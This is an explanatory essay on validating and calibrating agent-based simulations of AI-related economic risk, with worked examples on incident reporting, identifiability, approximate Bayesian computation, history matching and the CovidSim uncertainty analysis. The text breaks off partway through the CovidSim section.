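# Validating agent-based simulations of AI-driven risk when their mechanisms are only partly observed

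## What the simulations are and what validation means

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individual actors follow rules and interact. The programmer writes rules for workers, or for people who catch and pass on a virus, and the computer adds up the results to get the unemployment rate or the size of the epidemic, instead of using an equation for the total. Researchers use such models to study epidemics, economies and disaster response. Some now use them to study harms that artificial intelligence might cause, such as lost jobs, wider wage gaps, accidents at firms that adopt AI tools, and competition that leads AI developers to skimp on safety.

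Simulations are attractive because many of these harms lie in the future, and no government can run its economy twice to compare two policies. But the people who build the simulations can observe only some of the mechanisms they are modeling, and they have little data to check the rest against. Validation means finding out whether a model is still good enough for its intended use.

### One month in a simulated economy

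An agent-based simulation might contain a thousand firms, each of which can buy an AI tool for answering customers. Fifty have it at the start. Every month, each firm without the tool counts how many of five other firms, its neighbours, use it. It then adopts the tool with a probability of 2 per cent plus 10 percentage points for each neighbour that uses it, so a firm with three such neighbours has a 32 per cent chance. A firm that puts all its customer work through the tool has a 1 per cent chance each month of a harmful failure, such as a leaked customer file, and the chance is proportionally lower if only part of the work goes through it. When a failure becomes public, the firm's neighbours put off adopting for three months. At the end of each month, the program records how many firms use the tool and how many failures occurred.

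If we ignore failures and scatter the fifty users evenly, about 43 firms adopt in the first month and roughly 60 in the second. If the fifty instead form a closed trade and are neighbours only of each other, only about 19 firms adopt in the first month, although the rule and the number of users are the same. Modellers simulate individuals to capture differences like this, which an equation for the average firm would miss.

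Chopra (2025), in *Large Population Models*, gives the general form. In slightly simplified notation:

sᵢ(t+1) = f( sᵢ(t), messages from i's neighbours, i's behaviour, e(t) )

e(t+1) = g( s(t), e(t), θ )

x(t) = h( s(t) )

The state of actor i at time t is sᵢ(t), which records whether the firm has the tool and how much work goes through it. The messages carry news of adoptions and incidents, and the behaviour is the firm's choice. The environment e holds what all firms share, such as the tool's price. The parameters θ set how strongly each rule acts (the 2 per cent, the 10 points and the 1 per cent), and they also enter the messages and the environment. The totals x are often the only part with a measured real-world counterpart. Since f and g usually contain random draws, each run yields one possible history, so modellers repeat the run many times. Chopra also warns against confusing an "agent"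 in this field, which is a simulated person or organisation, with an "AI agent", which is software that carries out tasks for a user.

A hybrid simulator combines different kinds of components. In *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026), a large language model receives a worker's employment status, occupation, wage and exposure to AI, and selects an action from a short list that includes Upgrade, Migrate, Resist and Exit/Seek. Fixed rules then update the worker's job, wage and occupation before the next round. The modeller doesn't have to write out how a worker chooses, but as a result there is no written rule to inspect.

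These simulations are spreading into policy. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates the adoption of AI using generative agents, which are simulated actors driven by a generative AI model. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) describes a "policy simulation laboratory" for AI regulation. The laboratory represents a proposed law as a change in costs or compliance requirements, and its outputs include harm reduction, effects on innovation, and side effects such as "compliance theatre". The design also calls for actors "calibrated to empirical distributions", many of which do not yet exist for AI.

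### What nobody observes

A ministry that wanted to use the thousand-firm simulation for real decisions would lack some parameter values, starting with the rate of harmful failures. The 1 per cent used above is invented, but somebody could in principle estimate the real rate by counting failures and dividing by the number of firms at risk.

It would also involve hidden states, which are quantities that the model tracks but nobody records. For example, a survey can establish that a firm "uses AI", but seldom whether three people paste in the odd email or the whole complaints desk runs on the tool. The extent of use differs from firm to firm and changes every month, so a single estimate can't capture it. Even the firm may not know how much its staff use a tool, because some may do so without their managers' knowledge.

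The rules themselves are also uncertain. The example assumed that a manager waits three months after hearing that a competitor's tool has leaked a customer file. She might instead buy the tool and have a person check its output, or carry on as planned. This is structural uncertainty, and it is harder to handle than uncertainty about a number, because a modeller can try a range of values for a rate but has no comparable range of all possible rules.

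Which mechanism is right matters most when a policy changes. For example, a law that forces firms to publish every AI incident would slow adoption if managers respond to bad news by waiting. If they respond by adding checks, adoption would continue and failures would fall. If they ignore the news, the law would have no effect. As long as few incidents have become public, all three versions of the model produce much the same adoption curve for past years, so a good match with that curve gives no reason to prefer any of them.

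### Checking the program, the fit and the use

Verification means checking that the program does what its designers specified. A programmer might follow one simulated firm through twelve months line by line, or set the failure probability to zero and confirm that no failures occur. A program can pass every such check even if its simulated firms don't resemble any real ones.

Calibration means choosing parameter values, or a probability distribution over them, that make the output agree with data. Chopra notes that several sets of values may agree with the same observations, because these models are random and the real system is only partly visible. In practice, calibration is often looser than this definition suggests. When researchers proposed agent-based models for tobacco regulation, Sanstad looked to energy modelling for lessons in *Assessing Agent-Based Models for Regulatory Applications*.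 He found that energy modellers commonly borrow parameter values from studies whose models had a different structure, or tune them informally until the output follows the historical trend. Where the literature supports only a range, they usually take the midpoint.

Running a model once, with a midpoint value for each uncertain input, hides how much the output could vary. Uncertainty analysis runs the model over the whole plausible range of its inputs to see how widely the outputs spread. For example, if the evidence puts the monthly failure rate between 0.1 and 2 per cent, the expected number of failures among 500 firms that put all their customer work through the tool ranges from one every two months to ten a month. Sensitivity analysis finds which inputs account for that spread, and so which are most worth measuring better. Both work only with the rules that the modeller has programmed.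 If managers in every version of the model wait after an incident, varying the length of the wait will not show what happens when they add checks.

Validation means checking whether a model represents the real system well enough for a stated purpose. Sanstad warns that the word has no settled meaning across disciplines, but Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, divides the work into four parts that apply to many kinds of simulation. Conceptual model validation examines the model's theories and assumptions, for example that firms imitate others in their trade. Verification checks the program. Operational validation compares the model's output with the real system's behaviour under the conditions in which the model is meant to be used. Data validity concerns the observations on which the other three depend, for instance whether "uses AI" meant the same thing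 in two years of a survey. Sargent notes that validation attempts often fail because of the data.

He also wants modellers to set the accuracy they require before they start building the model or very early in the process, so that they aren't tempted to call whatever fit they achieve good enough. If the model misses that accuracy under one set of intended conditions, it is invalid for those conditions. Meeting it under many sets does not guarantee that the model will meet it under the rest.

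How to do operational validation depends on whether anyone can collect data on the system's behaviour. When nobody can, Sargent advises exploring the model's output thoroughly, asking experts whether it looks reasonable, and comparing it with other valid models. He accepts that very high confidence is then usually out of reach. Comparison with other models is less useful for AI risk because few models have a record of success, and two simulators that share an untested assumption will agree for that reason alone.

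Sparse data also weaken validation tests. Sargent calls the chance of rejecting a valid model the "model builder's risk" and the chance of accepting an invalid one the "model user's risk", and he insists on keeping the user's risk small. With only a handful of observations, a statistical test rarely rejects any model, so the user's risk is large. A model may then be reported as "consistent with the data" only because there were too few data to reject it.

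### Valid for what?

The same model can be adequate for one question and useless for another. Troost, Huber and colleagues (2023), in *How to keep it adequate*, express this as an argument with two premises. The first is that if a simulation meets conditions U and produces result R, we may conclude Z. The second is that this simulation meets U and produces R. Running the simulation shows whether it produces R, but validation has to show that it meets U, and the conditions U must include depend on Z.

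A researcher might use the thousand firms to show that imitation alone *could* produce a sudden rush into AI tools. That is a claim about the model and a hypothesis for others to test, so it needs little more than a correct program and coherent rules. A forecast that 400 firms will use the tool in two years also needs the right rules, good parameter values, a good estimate of the starting state, and reliable assumptions about prices and other outside conditions.

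Ranking two policies falls in between. The absolute numbers can be wrong as long as the order is right, and errors that shift both results equally cancel out. Troost and colleagues recommend comparing the options in pairs, with the same parameter values and random draws for both, at every combination of inputs tested. But an error in the rule that the policy acts on does not cancel out. Ranking the incident-publication law against an alternative would depend on how managers respond to bad news, which nobody has observed.

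Errors can also matter more in one direction than in the other. Troost and colleagues give an example from an earlier paper by two of them, in which analysts simulate farmers who foresee the effects of climate change perfectly, choose the best possible response and help one another without favouritism. Real farmers do none of this, so the model would fail an ordinary comparison with data and would almost surely overstate past incomes. Yet if even these ideal farmers go hungry, the analysts may conclude that real ones probably will too. They could conclude nothing about real farmers if the ideal ones prospered. The analysts do need to check that the model computes the best achievable outcome, for example by looking for real farmers who did better than it allows. A simulation of AI adoption could take the same approach, with firms that react to every incident at once and in the safest way open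 to them. Many failures in such a model would be alarming, but few failures would not show that real adoption is safe.

The paper turns this reasoning into a twelve-step protocol. Modellers first state the question, the precision it requires, and the knowledge and data available. They then ask whether the observed situations represent those the question is about, break the model into components, and list the candidate rules and parameter ranges, including plausible ones that they will not test. They start fitting only after checking that the data could distinguish between the candidates. Finally, they carry the remaining uncertainty through to the results and compare it with the required precision. If the uncertainty is too large, they conclude that present knowledge cannot answer the question, which the paper considers an equally valuable result. The paper describes the protocol as a hypothesis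 that needs practical testing.

Verhoog, Ghorbani and Dijkema (2016) review validation methods in *Modelling socio-ecological systems with MAIA* and write that comparison with data "cannot always be applied" to agent-based models, mainly because many of these models explore systems that do not yet exist and have no history. Experts and stakeholders can then judge whether the model is useful. Troost and colleagues cite the paper as an example of dismissing empirical validation of agent-based models altogether, which is a stronger position than the one Verhoog and colleagues state in their review. Verhoog and colleagues modelled a new type of biogas network in the Netherlands, then at the pilot stage, and specialists from the network operator commented on successive versions of the model.

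The argument is strong for AI, where the systems of interest often don't exist yet. Troost and colleagues accept much of it. They write that after a structural break, past accuracy no longer measures future accuracy, and a model then has to rest on knowledge of how the system works inside. But data can still eliminate candidate sets of rules where they imply visibly different behaviour in situations that someone has observed. Parts of a model can also be tested when the whole can't. Nobody has observed a given group of farmers living in a warmer climate, but crops already grow in warmer and colder regions, so a plant-growth component can be tested against observations from those regions.

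This seems the better position. One could study how managers reacted to earlier data breaches and use the findings to narrow the incident rule, stating explicitly the assumption that they react to AI failures in a similar way. Expert review is also useful, though experts on AI adoption have had only the same few years to observe it as everyone else.

### Why the data are few

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) trace much of the uncertainty about AI risk to a lack of historical data, unequal access to information, and the difficulty of interpreting how the systems work. They add that the technology changes rapidly and that possible losses are heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme events may account for much of the total harm.

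Observations go out of date quickly because developers replace their systems within months. For example, a failure rate measured on last year's tool describes a product that firms may no longer use.

A small sample puts only a loose upper limit on the rate of a rare event. Suppose a researcher follows 200 firms for a year (2,400 firm-months) and sees no severe failure. If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, the researcher can rule out only rates above about one in 800 per firm per month, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Monthly rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 are both consistent with the data, but among a million firms the first would mean about 1,000 severe failures a month and the second about 10.

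Incidents can also go unreported. The number of reported incidents is the number that occurred multiplied by the share reported, and a firm whose chatbot has leaked a customer file has good reasons not to disclose it if the law allows. The records that would help most, such as usage logs, internal incident reports and notes of what managers decided afterwards, are held by the firms.

Tests of what AI systems can do are much easier to find. But Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. A simulation can take a tool's test score as given, though someone still has to specify the steps that lead from that score to a harm. Those steps include how much work the firm gives the tool and what its managers do when something goes wrong.

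## Fitting a simulator to a few observations

For many AI harms, the only available data are counts of the incidents that companies chose to report. Suppose companies run 1,000 deployments of an AI tool, and a public register receives 10 incident reports from them in a year, at most one per deployment. A modeller wants to set the rate at which the simulated tool causes harm.

A harm rate of 2 per cent fits if companies report half of their incidents, and a rate of 10 per cent fits equally well if they report a tenth. Either way, each deployment has a 1 per cent chance of producing a report, so both accounts give the same probability to 10 reports, or to any other number. Their predictions differ once the policy changes. If a law forced companies to report every incident, the register would receive about 20 incidents at a harm rate of 2 per cent and about 100 at 10 per cent.

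More reports of the same kind would not separate the harm rate from the reporting share. With a million deployments and 10,000 reports, the modeller would know precisely that the two multiply to 1 per cent, but would still not know either one. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. Here, only the product of the harm rate and the reporting share is identifiable.

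Now suppose that an inspector examines 100 deployments picked at random, finds every incident that occurred in them, and counts 2. If each deployment has an independent probability p of an incident, the binomial formula gives the chance of that result:

P(2 incidents in 100) = 4,950 × p² × (1 − p)⁹⁸

The 4,950 is the number of ways to choose 2 deployments out of 100. The formula gives 0.273 for a harm rate of 2 per cent and 0.0016 for a rate of 10 per cent, so the audit result is about 170 times as likely at the lower rate. The sample is still small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval from the audit alone runs from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. But the audit can distinguish between the two accounts, which reports from a million more deployments could not, because the inspector counts harm directly instead of relying on companies to report it.

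This works only if the modeller knows the inspector's detection rate. If the true incident rate is 10 per cent, an inspector who catches one incident in five would also expect to find 2 in 100 deployments, so a modeller who didn't know the detection rate still couldn't determine the true incident rate.

### Keeping the draws that fit

The binomial formula is an example of a likelihood, which gives the probability of the data for any parameter value. Modellers can rarely write one down for an agent-based model, because its totals depend on thousands of random choices that affect one another. Approximate Bayesian computation uses repeated simulation instead. McCulloch, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Agent-Based Models using Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, use its simplest version, which works as follows:

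1. Choose a prior, which is a probability distribution over the parameters before the data come in.
2. Draw one set of parameter values from the prior.
3. Run the simulator with those values.
4. Measure the distance between the output and the data.
5. Keep the draw if the distance is below a tolerance, ε, and discard it otherwise.
6. Repeat until enough draws have survived.

The surviving draws approximate the posterior, which is the distribution over the parameters once the data have been taken into account.

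In the incident example, a modeller with no other knowledge might draw the harm rate and the reporting share independently, each anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. If she accepts only draws that produce exactly 10 reports, she keeps about one in 220. If she accepts 8 to 12 reports, she keeps about one in 44. McCulloch and colleagues explain that a tolerance near zero gives an almost exact posterior but rejects nearly every run, while a looser one needs fewer runs but may bias the result.

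With either tolerance, the surviving draws lie along a curve. It runs from a world where 1 per cent of deployments cause harm and companies report every case to one where every deployment causes harm and companies report one case in a hundred. The reports can't be used to tell where on this curve the truth lies, so the spread of draws along it comes from the prior. If the modeller publishes the average harm rate of these draws, that figure will mostly reflect her own starting assumption.

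The method also needs many runs, which is a problem when each run takes an hour. Some newer approaches do the fitting with a trained neural network or with gradients computed through the simulator. Some epidemic modellers correct a running simulation as new data arrive.

### Discarding what cannot fit

History matching is a cheaper way to begin. It looks for parameter values that the modeller can safely rule out, and leaves the question of which remaining values are most probable for later. McCulloch and colleagues score each candidate x by its implausibility:

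I(x) = (z − f(x))² / (V_o + V_s + V_m)

Here z is the observation and f(x) is the simulator's output. V_o is the variance from observation error, and V_s is the variance between runs that use the same parameters but different random draws. V_m is the variance from model discrepancy, the difference between the model and the real process that remains with the best parameter values. If there are several outputs, each set of parameter values is judged by its worst score.

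Suppose a candidate predicts 30 incident reports where the register received 10. The squared error is 400. With a variance of 4 for errors in the register and 30 for randomness between runs, the implausibility is 400/34, or about 12, and the modeller discards the candidate. But if she believes that even a well-fitted model could be wrong by about 12 reports, she adds 12², or 144, to the denominator. The implausibility is then about 2.2, and she keeps the candidate.

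McCulloch and colleagues discard candidates that score 3 or more. They cite a rule that at least 95 per cent of a single-peaked distribution lies within three standard deviations of its mean. Their formula squares the error, so an error of three standard deviations gives a score of 9, and a cut-off of 3 is stricter than the rule requires. After each round, or wave, the modeller samples again from the surviving region, recalculates the variances and repeats the test, until the region stops shrinking.

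If the fit leaves out model discrepancy, the fitted parameters will compensate for the model's mistakes. For example, if real managers add checks after an incident but simulated managers can only wait, the fitted waiting time will make up for the missing rule and will not describe anything real managers do.

It is hard to say how large the allowance for model error should be. McCulloch and colleagues estimate it by running the simulator at a spread of parameter values and measuring how much its errors vary. This is practical, but the simulator's error at poor parameter values is not the same as the error that would remain at the best ones.

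### From a toy model to Scottish cattle farms

McCulloch and colleagues combined the two methods by using history matching to narrow the range of candidates, then using what was left as the prior for approximate Bayesian computation. They first tried this on Sugarscape, a toy model in which 100 agents move around a grid, gather sugar and die if they run out. The two unknowns were the largest appetite an agent could have, from 1 to 4, and the furthest it could see, from 1 to 16 squares. The researchers set these to 4 and 6, ran the model, and treated the number of survivors, 66, as their observation. Model output used as an observation is called pseudo-data, and it is useful because the researchers know the right answer.

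After ten waves of history matching, approximate Bayesian computation gave the highest probability to an appetite of 4 and a vision of 7, and a slightly lower probability to the true values, 4 and 6. A single population count was not enough to distinguish the two pairs.

McCulloch and colleagues' next model simulates birds that leave their group to look for a vacant territory. The combined method needed 3,185 runs to fit the model's two unknown probabilities, while an earlier team had needed more than 11,000 to get similar results from approximate Bayesian computation alone. When McCulloch and colleagues compared the two approaches directly on 91 sets of pseudo-data, the combined method saved 1,579 runs on average.

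They then turned to a model of Scottish cattle farms, built to explain why medium-sized farms were disappearing. Each year, every simulated farmer decides whether to enlarge the herd, shrink it or leave it alone. Four things may affect the decision: whether the farmer has a successor, whether farming is only a secondary source of income ("leisure"), whether to diversify into tourism as neighbours have done, and whether to hire a professional manager. The researchers calibrated the model's rules rather than its numerical parameters. They switched each of the four influences on or off, which gave 16 versions of the model.

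The data were 39 numbers, the counts of small, medium and large farms in a compulsory annual survey from 2000 to 2012. The researchers treated errors in the survey as negligible. They measured a version's error as the average gap between its figures and the real ones over the 13 years, divided by the typical year-to-year change in the real figures.

They ran each of the 16 versions 100 times. The first wave of history matching left seven versions, the second left four, and the third removed none. All four remaining versions included succession and leisure. An earlier study of the same model had kept the same four using a different selection method.

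McCulloch and colleagues then applied approximate Bayesian computation to the four remaining versions. At the initial tolerance, it accepted 53 of 100 runs of the version with succession, leisure and hired managers, and no runs of the other three. When they loosened the tolerance, it accepted most runs of both that version and the one with all four influences, but fewer than a quarter of the runs of the two versions without hired managers. They conclude that hired managers probably help explain the growth of large farms, which history matching alone had not shown.

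In the last wave, the simulation's average error was 1.8 times the typical yearly change for small farms, 2.2 times for medium farms and 5.6 times for large ones. A simulation that runs for 13 years without correction will drift, so errors larger than a typical yearly change are unsurprising. But results hardly varied between runs of the same version, so the errors come from the rules or the starting conditions, not chance.

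It is less clear what surviving the test means. The allowance for model discrepancy was the average error of the competing versions, so each version's score depended partly on how poorly the others fitted. Adding a few versions that fitted very badly would have raised the allowance and made all the others look more plausible. This is a reasonable way to rank versions, but it doesn't meet Sargent's requirement that the standard of accuracy be fixed in advance. The researchers also used all 13 years of data to choose between versions, leaving no held-out data to test the result. They call leisure farming and the lack of successors the "primary driving forces" behind the decline of medium-sized farms. The evidence supports the narrower claim that, of the 16 versions they wrote, those without these two influences fitted worse.

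The 39 numbers did not settle whether to include the tourism rule, since only two of the four survivors include it. They would therefore be little help to a government that wanted to know what a subsidy for farm tourism would do.

### Bias in a very simple model

Cattle farming is a complicated business, and one might hope that a simpler model with better data would escape these problems. Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, tested a standard model of how opinions spread. Each agent holds an opinion between −1 and 1. At each step, two agents meet at random. If their opinions differ by no more than a confidence bound ε (a different quantity from the tolerance above), each moves towards the other by a fraction μ of the gap, which is called the convergence rate:

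new xᵢ = xᵢ + μ(xⱼ − xᵢ) if |xⱼ − xᵢ| ≤ ε; otherwise xᵢ stays the same

The population tends towards agreement when the bound is wide, and splits into camps that no longer influence each other when it is narrow. Borile and colleagues softened the bound slightly, so that a meeting becomes less likely to succeed as the gap between opinions grows, which let them write down a likelihood. They generated pseudo-data and looked for the parameter values that made those data most probable. They assumed that the analyst knows every agent's starting opinion, who met whom, and which meetings succeeded, but no one has such records for managers talking to each other about AI tools.

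When they knew the convergence rate, they could recover the confidence bound well. The estimate was slightly off in short runs, and the error shrank towards zero as the runs got longer. (They also state an exact ceiling for this bias, but the last step of their printed proof fails, because it would need T numbers, none larger than a quarter, to add up to more than 4T.)

The convergence rate was harder to recover, even with a known confidence bound. Estimates were consistently about 10 to 15 per cent too high, and longer runs did not remove the bias. Borile and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop causes it. Only successful meetings provide information about the convergence rate, and these are more common when opinions are converging quickly, so the informative records come disproportionately from histories in which convergence looks fast. Their experiments set the true rate at 0.5, the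 highest the model allows, so the bias may differ at lower rates.

When both parameters were unknown, the result depended on their true values. In some cases there was one clear best fit, slightly off the true values. In others there were several local best fits, joined by what the paper calls a "flat valley" of combinations that fit almost equally well. The paper distinguishes structural identifiability (whether perfect data could reveal the parameters) from practical identifiability (whether finite, noisy data can). In the incident example the problem is structural, so only a new kind of observation helps. In a flat valley, more data of the same kind might eventually be enough, but a modeller with a short record will not have enough.

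### Reporting a set instead of a value

If the data cannot single out one value, a modeller can report all the values that the data allow. Bai, Balch and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Over-Parametrized Simulation Models*, call this collection the eligibility set. With unlimited data, it would contain every parameter value whose simulated outputs have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. With N real observations, it contains every value that comes close enough:

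E = { θ : d(simulated outputs at θ, real data) ≤ η }

For a single output, d is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between two curves, one for the real data and one for the simulated data. Each curve shows the share of observations at or below every possible value. The threshold η comes from statistical theory and is about 0.19 for 100 real and 100 simulated observations at the 95 per cent level. The modeller runs the simulator with many candidate parameter values and keeps those whose gap is no larger than η. Under the method's assumptions, the true parameter value will pass this test at least 95 per cent of the time. A rejected value is therefore probably wrong, but an accepted value may be wrong too.

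Bai and colleagues demonstrate this with a queue in which customers arrive at a rate of 0.5 and the server can handle them at a rate of 1. The data are the average time that the first 100 customers spend in the system, which depends almost entirely on the difference between the two rates. The researchers tested 1,000 pairs of rates, and the accepted pairs lay around the line where the difference is 0.5. A search for the single best pair could have chosen one far from the true rates, such as 0.3 and 0.8, which have the same difference. If the arrival rate then doubled, the mistaken rates would give a rise in average time from 2 to 5, while the true queue would grow without limit.

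In a more elaborate queue, two parameters describe the gaps between arrivals, and their product is the average gap. With 1,000 observations, the accepted pairs still lay along a curve on which the product was about right. When the researchers fixed the other parameters at their true values and increased the data to 10,000 observations, the accepted set shrank towards the true pair. The difficulty was therefore practical rather than structural, but overcoming it took far more data than anyone has on AI incidents.

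A modeller can still use a set of parameter values to answer a policy question, by searching it for the lowest and highest outcomes. We can be as confident that the true outcome lies between them as we are that the true parameters lie in the set. In the incident example, if we take the 1 per cent chance of a report as exact, full reporting could reveal anywhere from 10 to 1,000 incidents. Adding the audit lowers the upper end to about 70. That range is wide, but unlike the average of the surviving draws, it does not depend on a prior.

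Bai and colleagues admit two limitations. In a model with many parameters, nobody can check enough combinations to map the whole set. The method also assumes that the model would reproduce reality if it had the right parameter values. This assumption is the one most in doubt for a simulator of AI risk, because the simulator's rules are partly guesses. If it fails, the accepted values may all be wrong, and the 95 per cent guarantee no longer applies.

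### Testing the fitting procedure

A calibration can also go wrong because the fitting method is faulty. Horii, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration verification for stochastic agent-based disease spread models*, show how to check for this with simulation-based calibration. The modeller draws a parameter value from the prior, runs the simulator with it, and fits the output as though it were real data. She then takes, say, 50 draws from the resulting posterior and notes where the true value ranks among them. If the fitting method is sound, then over hundreds of repetitions every rank from 0 to 50 should come up about equally often. If the true value ranks too often near 0 and 50, the posteriors are too narrow and the method is overconfident.

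Horii and colleagues applied the test to a small epidemic model in which 100 agents move around a square and an infected agent exposes anyone within a certain distance. The unknown parameter was how fast the agents move. In a larger version, with two groups of 100, the chance of jumping from one group to the other was also unknown. They compared two fitting methods. The first approximated the likelihood by dividing each epidemic into five periods, estimating from thousands of runs how probable each number of new infections was in each period, and multiplying the five probabilities. The second was approximate Bayesian computation with 85,000 stored runs.

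The approximate likelihood failed the test, with too many ranks at both ends. Horii and colleagues mainly blame its approximations, including the multiplication, which treats the five periods as independent even though people infected in one period infect others in the next. The method therefore partly counts the same evidence several times. For example, when an epidemic produced no new infections, the method concentrated its posterior on a tiny region, although a wide range of parameter values could have led to that outcome. Approximate Bayesian computation showed no statistically significant fault.

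The faulty method had looked acceptable under a more common check, in which modellers run the fitted model many times and see whether the data fall inside the band that covers 95 per cent of the runs. Horii and colleagues tried this on 100 simulated epidemics, and in 80 of them the data stayed inside the band throughout. A research team with one real epidemic would therefore most likely have missed the fault. Even a sound method would sometimes fail this check, because the band covers 95 per cent of runs at each moment separately.

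McCulloch and colleagues ran a related test on their bird model. A 95 per cent interval should contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. With approximate Bayesian computation alone, the intervals contained it in 92 per cent of the tests for one parameter and 97 per cent for the other. With history matching first, these figures fell to 90 and 93 per cent. The differences are small for 91 tests, but they suggest that the intervals may have become somewhat too narrow when history matching was used to reduce the number of runs.

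Simulation-based calibration can expose a bad fitting method but can't prove that a method is good. A method that ignored the data and returned the prior every time would pass. A correct fit to the 10 incident reports would also pass, since its posterior would be as wide as it should be. The test also doesn't show whether the model resembles the real world, because the same model produces all the data. Horii and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend running the test before comparing a model with real observations.

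### Borrowing data from other risks

When there are no data on an AI system, a modeller can borrow some from a process that resembles it. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls the results "lookalike distributions" and gives the example of a warehouse where an AI-driven robot takes over the picking of goods. Picking times for ordinary mechanical systems are available, and most of the robot's picks may well follow them. To allow for failures that only an AI system would have, Perrier mixes in a second distribution in which extreme delays are much more common:

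F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) F_machine(t) + ε F_extreme(t)

Each F(t) is the probability that a pick takes no longer than t, and ε is now the share of picks that go badly wrong. Perrier uses expert judgement to set ε and the severity of the extreme delays, and revises both as evidence comes in. The alternative is to start from the older process unchanged, re-estimate its parameters as records of the AI system accumulate, and test whether the assumed shape of the distribution still fits.

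This is a reasonable way to start, and a stated guess for ε is better than a model in which extreme failures can't happen. But the borrowed data describe only the ordinary picks. The model's estimates of rare disasters therefore depend mostly on ε and the extreme distribution, and the mechanical records can't check either. New records correct the guess slowly, because a few hundred normal picks are compatible with very different values of ε.

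The choice of analogy can also decide the result. The modeller with 10 incident reports could borrow the reporting share from another industry. A share of one half gives a harm rate of 2 per cent, and one tenth gives 10 per cent. Her simulation will match the register perfectly in both cases, so the match is no evidence that she picked the right industry. She can run the simulation with several analogies and see whether her preferred policy stays the same. If it changes, auditing a hundred deployments would probably help her more than looking further for a better analogy.

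## Epidemic simulators that were checked against outcomes

In early 2020, governments had to decide how to contain COVID-19 before anyone had measured how easily the virus spread, how many infected people had no symptoms, or how far people would cut their contacts when told to. They relied partly on simulators in which modellers had guessed many of these quantities. People who simulate the harms of AI are in much the same position, but the epidemic modellers could within months compare their forecasts with counts of infections and deaths.

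CovidSim, an agent-based model from Imperial College London, helped shift British policy from herd immunity towards suppressing the virus. A smaller model at Cornell University helped the university decide whether to bring its students back. Both had more unknown parameters than anyone could measure in time, so researchers needed a way to try many values at once and find out which parameters mattered.

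### Sampling the inputs and dividing up the variance

A modeller who tries ten values of one uncertain input needs ten runs. With ten uncertain inputs, a full grid of ten values each takes ten billion. Latin hypercube sampling covers the range of every input with whatever number of runs, n, she can afford:

1. Divide the range of each input into n slices of equal probability.
2. Draw one value from each slice.
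3. Shuffle each input's list of values separately.
4. Run the simulator with the first value on every list, then with the second, and so on.

With two inputs and five runs, the method places exactly one run in each fifth of each input's range, whereas a grid would need 25 runs to try five values of each. The method doesn't cover every combination, though. With 20 inputs, splitting each range into just a high and a low half gives more than a million combinations, and 2,000 runs miss nearly all of them.

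Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of the output Y among the inputs. The first-order index of input Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

To get the numerator, the modeller fixes Xᵢ at one value, averages the output over all the other inputs, and sees how much this average varies as she changes Xᵢ. The total index also counts the effects that Xᵢ has in combination with other inputs:

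Tᵢ = E( Var[Y | all inputs except Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

Here she fixes everything else, measures how much the output varies with Xᵢ, and averages the result over all settings of the other inputs.

In the model Y = X₁ × X₂, X₁ might be the number of contacts an infected person has and X₂ the chance that a contact passes on the virus, both rescaled to be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The variance of Y is 7/144. For a fixed X₁, the average of Y is X₁/2, which has a variance of 3/144 as X₁ changes. The first-order index of X₁ is therefore 3/7, and by symmetry so is that of X₂. The remaining 1/7 is due to the interaction, because contacts matter more when each one is riskier. Each input's total index is 3/7 + 1/7 = 4/7. The two totals add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

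Suppose the modeller instead varies only X₁ and holds X₂ at 0. Every run gives 0, so she concludes that contacts don't matter. If she had held X₂ at 1, the output would have equalled X₁, and contacts would have seemed to be all that mattered. Rohr and Nardini (2025) warn in *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models* that varying one parameter at a time ignores interactions and can mislead modellers of complex systems. Sobol indices avoid this problem but take many runs. The usual sampling scheme needs N × (Q + 2) combinations of values for Q parameters, where a larger N gives more precise indices. For an agent-based model of a growing tumour with ten uncertain parameters, Rohr and Nardini chose N = 512, which required 6,144 combinations.

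The indices also depend on the ranges the modeller chooses, so a high index means that an input is both influential and poorly known. If a laboratory narrowed X₂ to between 0.9 and 1, the first-order index of X₁ would rise from 43 to over 99 per cent, even with the same formula for Y.

### CovidSim and the recorded deaths

CovidSim places simulated people on a detailed map of population density and has them meet in households, schools, universities and workplaces. Imperial's modellers adapted it from a simulator for planning against influenza and used it in Report 9 to compare combinations of measures against COVID-19. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Shutting schools increases Covid-19 deaths, study finds*, the government's SAGE advisory committee used Report 9 to initiate the national lockdown of March 2020.

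In February 2021, computational scientists in the Netherlands, Britain and Poland published an analysis of how much the forecasts depended on the inputs. They counted 940 parameters, many of which, such as the vaccination settings, had no bearing on COVID-19 at the time. With advice from the Imperial team, they tested 60 in exploratory rounds and kept the 19 that seemed to matter. They gave each of these a plausible range and treated every value in it as equally likely. To limit the number of simulation runs, they used an adaptive sampling method that starts with very few values of each input and adds more where the output responds most.

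They did 3,000 runs of each of two scenarios from Report 9. Both combined social distancing, school and university closures, isolation of suspected cases and household quarantine. Distancing and closures began when the weekly number of new intensive-care cases rose above one threshold and stopped when it fell below another. The strict scenario used thresholds of 60 and 15 cases and a basic reproduction number (R₀) of 2.4, which is the number of people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune or took precautions. The looser scenario used thresholds of 400 and 300 and an R₀ of 2.6.

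For the strict scenario, Report 9 had forecast 8,700 deaths, and a newer version of the code gave 9,500. When the group let the 19 inputs vary, the average forecast almost doubled, and some unlikely outcomes were five to six times as high as Report 9's figure. The three most influential inputs were how much social distancing reduced contacts, the delay before case isolation began, and the latent period, which is the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The latent period mattered mainly at the start. Their first-order indices added up to about half the variance in deaths in the strict scenario and two thirds in the looser one. The indices for all 19 inputs added up to just under 80 per cent and about 90 per cent respectively, and interactions between inputs accounted for the rest.

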